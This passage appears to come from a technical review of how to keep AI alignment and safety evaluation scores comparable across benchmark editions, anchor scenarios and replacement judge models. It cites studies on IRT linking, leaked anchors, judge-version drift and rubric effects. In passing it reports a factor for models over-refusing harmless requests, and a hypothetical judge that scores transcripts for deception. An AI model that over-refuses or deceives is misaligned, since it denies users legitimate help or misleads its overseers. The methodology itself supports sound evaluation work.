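The choice of anchors also affected the error. Habba and colleagues grouped similar questions and used a typical one from each group as an anchor. When they instead used the questions with the highest discrimination, the error was much larger, because those questions covered only a narrow part of the range. This agrees with the testing programmes' advice that an anchor should represent the whole test.

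These results are encouraging, but the benchmarks have answer keys, so there was no judge that could drift. The passage of time was also simulated, since the datasets added later did not come with newer models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used real release dates in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They estimated the parameters of questions in ARC, a science benchmark, from 2,998 models released before May 2024, and used them to measure 322 later models. The average error in reconstructed accuracy was about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.3 when they split the models at random, so the old parameters were slightly less accurate for newer models but still usable.

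### Linking through models that took everything

Li and colleagues' main method uses models as the anchor. Fitting thousands of questions at once takes too much computing, so they split each benchmark into subsets and fitted each one separately. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had 5,600 questions in 50 subsets. Each fit produced a scale with its own zero and unit. But all 3,467 calibration models had answered every question, so any difference between two subsets in the models' average level or spread had to come from the scales. They removed these differences with mean-sigma linking.

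Fixed-parameter calibration depends on unchanged scenarios, while linking through common models depends on unchanged models. If a developer replaces the auditor and the judge together, it can't rely on any frozen scenario values, so common models are the better choice. The difficulty is that a developer may have fewer than ten models, whereas Li and colleagues had thousands from a public leaderboard.

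Results on single questions are often not public, so outside readers usually have only the published averages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) links whole benchmarks through models' average scores. This lets it cover many more benchmarks, but it makes the result depend on arbitrary choices. For example, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles its weight, although the underlying answers are the same.

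### Eight safety benchmarks on IRT scales

Most of this work concerns capabilities, but *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-parameter formula to safety. It covers eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and up to 192 models. Each model answered each prompt once.

The researchers fitted each benchmark separately and then looked for common factors behind the models' eight θ values. Three factors explained 77% of the variance, against 47% for one and 69% for two:

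- Refusal strictness: models that refuse more of the harmful requests in HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark tend to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- Truthfulness: this factor combines TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse.
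- Contextual harm: this combines AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with the medical benchmark Health-ORSC.

Some of the statistical criteria favor two factors and others favor three, but they clearly rule out a single factor. A developer should therefore link two editions separately on each factor, not through a single average safety score. If the new edition has more tests of over-refusal, a strict model's average will fall and a permissive model's will rise, so no conversion of the average can be right for both.

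A short test was often enough to estimate the three factors and the benchmark scores. Three fixed sets of 25 prompts, less than 2% of the total, estimated the factors with lower error than random sets of the same size, although the errors were nearly equal for contextual harm (0.065 against 0.067). With adaptive testing, which chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier answers, about ten prompts estimated the full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34% less error than ten random prompts. With 50 prompts, random selection matched or beat adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks.

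This suggests that an edition could include a small block of old scenarios with little extra work. But it is easy to pick the wrong ones. The researchers fitted the formula to half the models, took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination and checked them on the other half. On AdvBench, these prompts kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. Without such a correction, a developer with few models would choose its anchors largely by luck.

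Language-model judges scored only HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which together supply 2,728 of the 5,067 prompts left after cleaning. A classifier scored Do-Not-Answer, a model that measures text similarity scored TruthfulQA, and simple text matching scored AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

These scoring methods line up with the three factors. All four benchmarks with language-model judges fall under refusal strictness, and both of those with text matching fall under contextual harm. This may be a coincidence, and the trade-off between refusing and over-refusing makes sense without any effect from the scoring method. But AdvBench and HarmBench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests and fall under different factors, as one would expect if the scoring method made a difference. Eight benchmarks are too few to settle this. The researchers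 treat the factor names as summaries of a pattern, not as established traits.

They also suggest that a lenient judge may explain why the HarmBench data fit better if even the weakest model has some chance of passing. A scenario's estimated difficulty therefore depends partly on how the judge grades, so a developer can't keep the frozen values after replacing the judge.

### A link built on seven systems

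METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of the measurement with version 1.1. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, linked the two versions through seven systems scored on both.

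Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so the conversion would be a constant shift on the log scale. The estimated slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one system gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result doesn't come from a single outlier. Costa's method ignores random errors in the old horizons, which would normally make the line flatter, so the true slope may be steeper.

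The effect grows with the gap between the models' horizons. If one system's horizon is 16 times another's on version 1.0, a slope of 1.206 makes it about 28 times as long on version 1.1, or 17 to 47 times across the confidence interval. Someone who joined the two series with a constant shift would mistake part of this increase in the ratio for faster progress.

Costa also linked MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, through six systems, and calculated how many systems each link would need.

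| Link | Common systems | Slope (95% interval) | Departure from 1 detectable with 80% power | Systems needed to detect a departure of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1, log scale | 7 | 1.206 (1.021 to 1.390) | 0.252 | 31 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro, log-odds scale | 6 | 0.976 (0.793 to 1.159) | 0.248 | 23 |

With six or seven systems, a stretch of 10 or 15% would usually go unnoticed. The MMLU link looks like a constant shift, but this is weak evidence because the comparison had so little power. The result also depends on the scale, since the slope for the same six systems is close to 1 in log-odds but 1.312 in raw percentages. Rubric scores are also bounded, so a developer linking them would face the same choice of scale.

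The figures of 31 and 23 assume that additional systems would be as noisy and as widely spread as the existing ones. Doubling the spread halves the standard error of the slope. If the other assumptions hold, about ten systems with twice the spread would be enough for the METR link, instead of 31. Costa therefore recommends choosing common systems from across the old score range and from different model families.

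A developer's recent models may all score between 1.5 and 2.5 on a 10-point alignment scale, which makes it hard to estimate how scores convert between editions across the rest of the scale. The developer could widen the range by adding older or deliberately misaligned models, if they are willing to assume that the same conversion holds for those models. Otherwise, they have to assume a constant shift and state that assumption.

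### When anchor scenarios leak

An anchor scenario has to be as hard for new models as it was for old ones. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) note that performance on a benchmark shifts through routine training, deliberate fine-tuning and incidental exposure to the test data. In alignment work, it can also shift because a developer that finds a failure will train the next model to avoid it, and that model may improve more on scenarios like the old ones than in general.

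Leaked anchors can distort scores even after the developer retires them. Suppose the calibration models in the second edition are really at θ = 0, but they have learnt the anchors and behave on them like models at θ = 1. A new scenario on which they behave safely half the time should get b = 0, but it gets b = 1. The developer then discovers the leak and retires the anchors. A later model is also at θ = 0 and has never seen any of the material. It behaves safely half the time on the new scenario, and its θ is estimated as 1 because that scenario still has the wrong b.

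The obvious remedy is to keep the anchors private, but then outsiders can't inspect them, and testing another company's model still usually means sending the scenarios to that company's servers. Adaptive testing limits this exposure by showing each model only a few questions. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the average question went to less than 12% of the models. A developer can also publish a sample of scenarios with each edition and reserve the rest as anchors.

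A statistical remedy is to give less weight to anchors that have drifted. If no anchor has drifted, each scenario's difficulty on the old scale minus its difficulty on the new scale should be about the same. If five anchors have differences of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.5, the last because the scenario leaked and became much easier, the mean is 0.9 and the median is 0.5. A link based on the mean would make every new model look 0.4 better than it is, while the leak would hardly affect a link based on the median.

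In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate version of this idea for Duolingo's English test, which keeps adding questions. They make a provisional link, drop the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, and repeat this up to five times. When fitting the final link, they penalise large discrepancies roughly in proportion to their size, rather than to their square as in ordinary least squares. They also repeat the fit for 200 plausible sets of item parameters, so that the results reflect the conversion's uncertainty.

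They linked four quarterly datasets in this way and compared the result with a single analysis of all the data. The two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.998. Each quarter had tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test takers, so a developer with much less data shouldn't expect anything like this precision.

Fixed-parameter calibration freezes a scenario's values, so it assumes that particular scenario has not changed. A conversion fitted to all the anchors together assumes only that they are stable as a group, as Jewsbury and colleagues point out, so some may drift up and others down. Robust linking is therefore safer when a developer suspects drift. Neither method helps if most of the anchors have leaked. If three of the five differences are 2.5, the median is also 2.5, and the two clean scenarios look faulty.

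### Scenarios that favour one model family

Sometimes an item is easier for one group than for another of the same ability. Testers call this differential item functioning (DIF). In the IRT formula, it adds a term δ for the group:

log-odds of success = a(θ − b) + δ

If two equally able families of models would each pass an item half the time, a δ of 0.5 for one family raises its success rate on that item to 62%. An anchor made of such items would show a difference in ability that doesn't exist.

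In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for this in five capability benchmarks, each covering between 1,823 and 5,000 models. They sorted the models into five families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. After adjusting for ability without using the family labels, they estimated how much each question still favoured each family. They then kept the half of the questions with the smallest family differences and rescored the models on those. To avoid circularity, they split the models by the account that had uploaded them, chose the questions using models from one half of the accounts, and rescored models from the other half.

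The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places. This was 17 to 29 points more than with random question sets of the same length and similar make-up. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the low-DIF questions made no more difference than random ones. Close pairs within a single family also swapped about 10 points more often than chance would explain, so family differences account for only part of the effect.

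The pattern of which questions favour which family also partly replicated between the two halves of the accounts. However, no family had the advantage on every benchmark, and analysing the questions' content didn't clearly explain the differences. A developer therefore can't remove the problem by avoiding certain topics and has to test its anchors on several families. Zheng and Yang also warn that their set of low-DIF questions is a diagnostic tool that isn't meant for linking scales, and that it doesn't show the other questions are faulty.

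A stable family advantage mostly cancels out when a developer compares only its own models. But a conversion built from those models, even if it is right for them, may be wrong for a competitor's model or for the developer's own next model if that comes from a very different training process.

### Too few models, or too similar

Researchers disagree somewhat about how many models an item calibration needs. Habba and colleagues found that 25 calibration models gave unstable errors on the leaderboard data, where about 100 were necessary, but that 25 were enough on MMLU. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that a random quarter of the available models gave almost the same order of question difficulty as the full set, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. That study used a simpler formula with only a difficulty for each question, and the order is easier to estimate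 correctly than the values. Linking needs the values, so Habba and colleagues' figures seem the better guide.

Safety benchmarks have results from fewer models. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), most of the benchmarks listed have results from about 80 models, but SafetyBench, with 11,435 questions, has results from only 29. An audit edition that compares five or six targets has too few to calibrate items at all. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) makes the same point about tracking a specialised model on a custom benchmark. A developer could calibrate a set of scenarios by running several dozen public models through it, but that would cost far more than the audit itself.

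If the calibration models are all alike, the anchors will also suit that group and may give little information about a much safer or much less safe model. An item gives the most information about a model that passes it about half the time. The information is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of passing, so a scenario gives about a thirteenth as much information about a model that passes it 98% of the time as about one that passes it 50% of the time. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports this weakness in its own anchor set. Its remedy is to generate new items near the level of the model under test and attach them to the existing scale.

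### Models that disappear or change

A model can serve as an anchor only while someone can run it. A developer can keep the weights of its own old models, but an outside evaluator loses access when a company withdraws a model. An anchor that changes without notice is worse, because the evaluator will attribute the resulting shift in scores to the new edition. Hosting companies can alter the software that runs a model, compress its weights or send requests to a different provider without changing the model's name.

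Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how to check for this. They collected new answers from 16 model addresses on 500 chosen prompts each, and compared the scored results with stored ones. The comparison correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It also did not separate two catalogue entries that appear to be the same model under different names.

Results from one model address differed from those collected two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA prompts, when repeated sampling suggested that 2.0% was normal. The model at that address had evidently changed its behaviour. Evaluators need to measure this normal rate of disagreement for each set of prompts and each scoring method, because results from unchanged models differed on a median of 2.8% of prompts under the Do-Not-Answer classifier and 25% under the TruthfulQA similarity score.

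Costa recommends a panel of open-weight models, tested repeatedly, as a lasting anchor. Anyone can keep a copy of these models, so no company can withdraw or alter them. But they may not respond to a new edition in the same way as the leading closed models, and there is little evidence on this so far. In Costa's sample of 62 systems, none of the 35 open-weight ones had a METR time horizon. Until evaluators have run such a panel alongside closed models for several editions, the best precaution is to test each old model on the new edition before the model is withdrawn, and to keep the transcripts.

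## What happens to scores when the judge is replaced, and can a conversion formula undo it?

A developer can rescore stored transcripts to see how a new judge changes old scores. If the new judge adds half a point to every score, the developer can measure that shift on a sample and subtract it from later scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether real judges change this simply. They compared three open-weight judges with their successors: Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2. Because these models can be downloaded, the researchers could keep each version fixed, which outsiders can't do with a model that a company hosts.

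The judges scored research proposals derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences. Human reviewers had already rated the submissions for soundness and identified flaws. Of the 348 proposals, 48 served as anchors: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The old and new judges had the same prompt and sampling settings, so any difference between their scores came from the change of version or from chance. The researchers wanted to check the common assumption that newer judges are harsher, and they registered their main tests in advance.

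### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang describe the score that a judge gives to an item x as

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of item x on separate criteria, and w lists the weight of each criterion. The judge adds the weighted assessments and a constant b, and the increasing function g converts the sum into a score.

In a hypothetical alignment evaluation, a judge rates each transcript for deception and harm, and combines the two ratings into a score for misaligned behaviour. The old judge gives deception a weight of 0.7 and harm 0.3, while the new one uses 0.4 and 0.6.

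| Transcript | Deception | Harm | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Q | 3 | 6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| R | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

P scored worse than Q under the old judge but better under the new one. No formula can undo this change of order. P and R both scored 4.8 under the old judge, so a formula that starts from the old score would have to turn 4.8 into 3.6 for one and leave it at 4.8 for the other.

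If only the offset b changes, every score shifts by the same amount and a conversion formula can correct it. If the response curve g becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost the same score to very different items. Once items P, Q and R all score 5, no formula can recover the differences between them from those scores alone.

For a sufficiently varied set of items, a conversion that preserves order exists only if the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a positive constant c. The conversion is then

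h(s) = g_new[c(g_old⁻¹(s) − b_old) + b_new].

Linear linking also assumes that h is a straight line. Nobody can observe the weights, so Zhang and Yang could only infer the kind of change from its effects on the scores.

### Results for the three judges

The table gives score shifts in units of the scores' standard deviation (SD). Kendall's τ is a rank correlation. It is 1 when two judges rank all the proposals in the same order and around 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

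| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Average shift on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Kendall's τ between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
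| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 SD more lenient than its predecessor on both sets of proposals, so newer judges were not consistently harsher. This change was the closest of the three to adding a constant to every score. Although it was more lenient, Qwen 3.6 separated sound from flawed proposals better than its predecessor did.

Gemma's average shift was small because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the top third. In an alignment evaluation, a change like this would make well-behaved models look better and badly behaved ones look worse, while the overall average might hardly move.

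Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it wrote a specific justification for each one, so a developer who read only the justifications would not have noticed the problem. In a separate task, it still listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Changing the sampling temperature made no difference, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the SD of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. On a set of 48 code reviews, the same model was 0.79 SD more lenient than its predecessor but used the scale normally. The fault therefore lay in the combination of model, prompt and task.

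Some of the turnover in the top 30% was chance. When Zhang and Yang ran each judge twice, 24% and 29% of the selection changed for the two Qwen versions, 24% and 11% for Gemma, and 38% and 3% for Mistral. (The 3% reflects a fixed rule for breaking ties among identical scores.) Changing versions raised turnover above the average of these same-version figures by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Total turnover in this calculation was 34 to 52%, a slightly different range from the table's, so the added points can't be subtracted from the table's figures. By this calculation, chance explains most of the turnover for Qwen and less than half of it for Gemma.

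Scores may also change because a newer judge has more knowledge of the subject. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals it was tested on, against 12% for Qwen 3.5. To test this explanation, the researchers gave both versions of Qwen and of Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. This closed the gap between versions by only 0.06 SD on average, and lists of irrelevant facts closed it by at least as much. The relevant facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had found, so expert notes might have more effect.

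### Fitting a conversion line

Zhang and Yang then tried to predict the new scores from the old ones with a straight line:

new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

The conversion line was fitted to 24 anchors and checked on other proposals. The criterion, set in advance, was that it should remove at least two-thirds of the average gap between versions. It failed for both Qwen and Gemma. Qwen's average gap went from 0.18 SD in one direction to 0.20 SD in the other, and Gemma's grew from 0.06 to 0.74 SD.

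The anchors caused part of Gemma's failure. Gemma 3 had scored all of them between 6 and 8, and such a narrow range left the slope almost undetermined, as scores from a group of similar models would. The fitted line, with a slope of 2.5, converted an old score of 7 to 5.8 and an old score of 4 to −1.7.

Lines fitted to random samples of the wider pool did better. With samples of 80 proposals, the line typically removed 81% of Qwen's average gap but 25% of Gemma's. It met the two-thirds requirement in 77% of the samples for Qwen and 23% for Gemma.

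Individual scores remained hard to predict, even with a line fitted to the whole pool. The line reduced the standard deviation of the differences between old and new scores from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma, both reductions of less than 8%. Adding a constant to every score changes the average difference but not the spread. A slope reduces the spread only if the old score helps predict how far an item's score will move, and here it helped little.

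Some of the remaining variation is chance, which no formula could remove. When the researchers repeated the scoring, the differences for individual proposals correlated at only 0.25 between the two passes for Qwen, so much of the variation was chance. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so most of the variation was a real change in how the judge scored particular proposals.

The written justifications help explain these changes. Another language model compared the two versions' justifications for each proposal. When a proposal's score moved by at least a point, the two versions had made the same assessment but scored it differently in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. For Gemma and Mistral, most large movements came with a change in the defects that the judge cited, and a conversion formula can't supply defects that the old judge missed.

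Qwen's results suggest that a conversion formula may work for averages over thousands of transcripts, which are mostly what developers publish. But a correction learned from one model's transcripts is right for another model only if the two models show a similar mix of behaviour. Rescoring the old transcripts with the new judge avoids this problem.

### An audit before the new judge takes over

Zhang and Yang propose a test that uses about 200 judge calls on anchors, including known good and bad items, to answer three questions in order.

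| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half the scores have the same value, or good and bad items are less than 0.30 SD apart | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The versions agree less with each other than either does with itself on a second run | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of items change sides of the pass mark | Calibrate on the anchors |

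The researchers settled the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they tested them on two other judges, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On the 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 but still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, and 12.5% of the proposals changed sides of the pass mark. The audit recommended calibration. On 220 further proposals, the shift was larger, at 0.73 SD, and the two judges disagreed on 33% of pass decisions. A rising curve fitted to the anchors reduced this disagreement to 19%. The curve could not change which proposals were in the top 30%, because it kept them in the same order.

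This result supports calibration for a pass mark, but the test applied only the thresholds for lost resolution and for pass decisions. On single runs over the anchors, Kendall's τ was 0.85 between the two GPT versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between repeated runs of the same version. By the rule in the second row of the table, the developer should have rescored. A developer moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 should also rescore under this rule, although Zhang and Yang treat that change as mainly a shift of origin. The rule may be too sensitive, since it sets no minimum for the drop in agreement.

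In a second test, on two DeepSeek models, the audit again recommended calibration, but the researchers did not check this recommendation on a larger set. They found that about 24 well-chosen anchors were enough to diagnose a healthy judge. Measuring the size of a shift takes more anchors, since the estimates from these were too high for Gemma and too low for GPT. An alignment developer would also need transcripts in which people had confirmed whether the misbehaviour occurred.

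### Larger shifts in reviews of scientific papers

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found much larger shifts among leading commercial models. In November 2026, twenty models scored submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, from 1 to 4. Guo counted a 3 or 4 as acceptance.

When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 4.6 as the judge, the acceptance rate on 183 randomly drawn submissions fell from 62% to 10%. When Gemini 4 Hydrogen replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rate on 60 submissions fell from 68% to 15%. No submission moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. Chance can't explain this, since rerunning the same model on about 24 papers changed at most five decisions.

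The order of the papers changed less. On another 57 submissions, the two Opus versions' acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points, but their percentile ranks for the papers correlated at 0.73. Ranks from two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or 0.94, so changing the version caused some real reordering as well as the shift in acceptance rates.

Stating the intended standard in the prompt did not make the versions' acceptance rates match. When Guo told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

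Guo also separated the criticism in a review from the final rating. After removing the ratings from the written reviews, Guo had each Opus version rate both its own critiques and the other's, without seeing the papers. On 79 submissions, the fall of 51 points split into three parts:

−51 = −35 (critique) + 14 (scorer) − 30 (verdict)

Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of papers in its full reviews, while Opus 5.5 accepted 14%. When each version rated its own critiques, the figures were 28% and 7%. Replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's lowered the acceptance share by 35 points, but Opus 5.5 was 14 points more lenient when given the same critique. The remaining 30 points of the drop came from the step between critique and verdict.

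A new judge model can be harsher or more lenient than the old one depending on what the judges read. Guo tested 22 papers both with and without showing the judges the paper being critiqued. Opus 5.5 rated the same critiques 17 points more leniently than Opus 4.6 when the judges saw only the critique, and 14 points more harshly when they also saw the paper. A developer that switches its judge from full transcripts to summaries could therefore change the effect of a judge upgrade, or even reverse it.

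The newer version also found more faults. After another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, the median critique from Opus 5.5 listed 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses against the text of 30 of the papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. If alignment judges improve in the same way, part of the apparent drift after an upgrade will come from better detection. Converting the new scores to the old scale would then bring back the old judge's mistakes.

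The two Opus versions agreed more when each had its own cut-off. When each accepted its own top 30%, they agreed on 46.5 of 56 papers on average, compared with 32.3 expected by chance and 32 under the original ratings. This method is close to equipercentile linking, and it works because both versions reviewed the same papers. A developer couldn't pass the best 30% of each new model's transcripts, because every model would then have the same pass rate, which would hide any progress.

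### Accuracy and agreement

A developer might expect judges of similar accuracy to be interchangeable. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets with reference labels. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges, only two showed a significant difference in accuracy after correction for multiple tests. Both were between the two smallest Qwen3 models, which have 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the smaller model was 46% accurate and the larger 62%. The accuracy of neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on the datasets that compare pairs of responses.

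Two judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. If each gets 80 out of 100 pairs right, they can disagree on as many as 40, because their mistakes may be on different pairs. Better judges kept some of their biases. The latest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, compared with 32% for the smallest Qwen3.

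Asking the same judge several times doesn't help much either. A majority vote of five runs raised the smallest Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model kept making the same mistakes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) also found that averaging repeated essay scores made them more stable but no more accurate. In that study, an upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Calibrating on 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove, which fits with the better of Zhang and Yang's results for averages.

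Switching to another company's judge can change more. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han (2026) had five judges from three providers rescore 4,000 comparisons of nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of model responses. Kendall's τ between each judge's ranking of the systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Zhang and Yang also found that switching model families was at least as disruptive as upgrading within one, with a median τ of 0.30 across twelve cross-family pairs. A new judge can therefore change even the order of the models in an edition.

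### Keeping the old judge

Keeping the old judge would avoid all these shifts, but it may be less accurate on new models' answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a question. They trained some judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models and others on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones.

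On mathematics problems, every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Training judges on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 percentage points. These judges were almost as accurate on the weaker models' answers as judges trained on them, and sometimes more accurate. Most of them were more accurate on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models', so the stronger models' answers were not simply harder to judge.

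This favours using the new judge on old transcripts over using the old judge on new ones. But Singh and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show that old and new judges make the same mistakes or that published scores carry over to a new judge. They also specially trained fairly small judges for questions with known answers, whereas an alignment audit may prompt a leading general-purpose model.

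### The same judge with a different rubric

Scores can shift even when only the judge's prompt changes. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve prompts on one Claude Sonnet judge. Depending on the prompt, the judge labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. Across the six target models, this range averaged 13.4 percentage points, and rewording alone accounted for up to 10.8 points on average.

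The length of the rubric also matters. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) used 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Six judges checked 500 scenarios, once against each rule separately and once against the whole list.

In one scenario, a model tells a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but no violation when it was given all 57 rules. Verdicts changed significantly for 65 to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and nearly all the changes were more lenient. All six judges were less likely to find a violation of a rule against pursuing objectives other than those the model was given.

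Liao and colleagues call a scenario inconsistent if

Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_c(s),

where Y_C(s) is the verdict on the whole list and the maximum is taken over the separate verdicts on each rule. A violation counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. The share of inconsistent scenarios rose from roughly 10 to 30% with two rules to 40 to 80% with all 57.

Some of this increase may come from the measure itself. If each separate check wrongly found a violation 2% of the time, independently of the others, 4% of scenarios with two rules and 68% of those with 57 would have at least one false alarm. Changes on individual rules are therefore better evidence that a longer list alters a judge's reading, although they don't show which reading is correct.

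Requiring the judge to give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict made three of the judges more consistent and two less so. Training was more effective, and cut one Gemma judge's inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to state their priorities and exceptions also helped. But each remedy changes the judge, so it creates the same problem of comparing new scores with earlier ones.

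Anthropic's September audit added new dimensions to a list of several dozen. If a judge scores all the dimensions in one call, additions like these could make it more lenient on the existing ones, so that every target appears to have improved. Scoring each dimension in a separate call would limit this effect. In the essay study, separate calls halved the tendency of one overall impression to influence all the scores. A developer can check for the effect by scoring stored transcripts with both the old and new rubrics.

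### Which results concern alignment judgments?

The experiments on rubric length and prompt wording concern alignment or safety judgments. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* also does, comparing how judge models apply an adapted version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude to 5,000 real-world scenarios. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models disagreed in more than half the scenarios. These studies show that alignment scores depend on the judge and its instructions, but none of them measures how scores change when a successor replaces the judge.

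The comparisons between successive versions come from research proposals, conference papers, code, essays and general preference data, so the size and direction of the changes may differ for alignment. Even from proposals to code, Qwen's shift of 0.3 SD became undetectable and Mistral's loss of resolution disappeared. Opus's fall of 52 points is therefore not a reliable forecast for an alignment audit. The argument about order still applies, because it holds for any material. If two transcripts have the same old score but different new ones, no formula based on the old score can be right for both.

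Alignment scores may also be harder to convert because serious misbehaviour is rare and most scores are near the bottom of the scale. Suppose a new judge scores transcripts with serious deception 4 points higher and leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises by 0.2 for an old model that seriously deceives in 5% of its transcripts, but by only 0.04 for a new model that does so in 1%. If the developer subtracts 0.2 from the new model's score to correct for the change of judge, it removes five times too much.

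## How can a change in the judge be told apart from a change in the model?

Examination boards face this problem when they mark essays, because human scorers can be stricter one year than the next. Many boards check for this with trend scoring, in which this year's scorers also mark a sample of answers from an earlier year, mixed in with the new ones. Any difference between the old and new marks on those answers estimates how far the scoring standard has moved.

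### Trend scoring in a licensing test

Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, studied this procedure on an American licensing test for new teachers. Multiple-choice questions made up 70% of the total score. The rest came from seven written answers, each marked from 0 to 3 by two scorers. The programme had used each of two test forms, A and B, on two occasions. On the second occasion, the new scorers also marked the written answers of just over 500 randomly chosen candidates from the first occasion.

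| Average total score | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| First group, original scorers | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| First group, new scorers | 84.3 | 82.0 |
| Second group, new scorers | 83.8 | 82.9 |

On form A, the second group scored 1.4 marks lower than the first. Stricter scoring accounts for 0.9 of those marks and the candidates for 0.5. On form B, more lenient scoring accounts for nearly half of the apparent gain of 1.7 marks. Without the middle row, both differences would seem to come entirely from the candidates.

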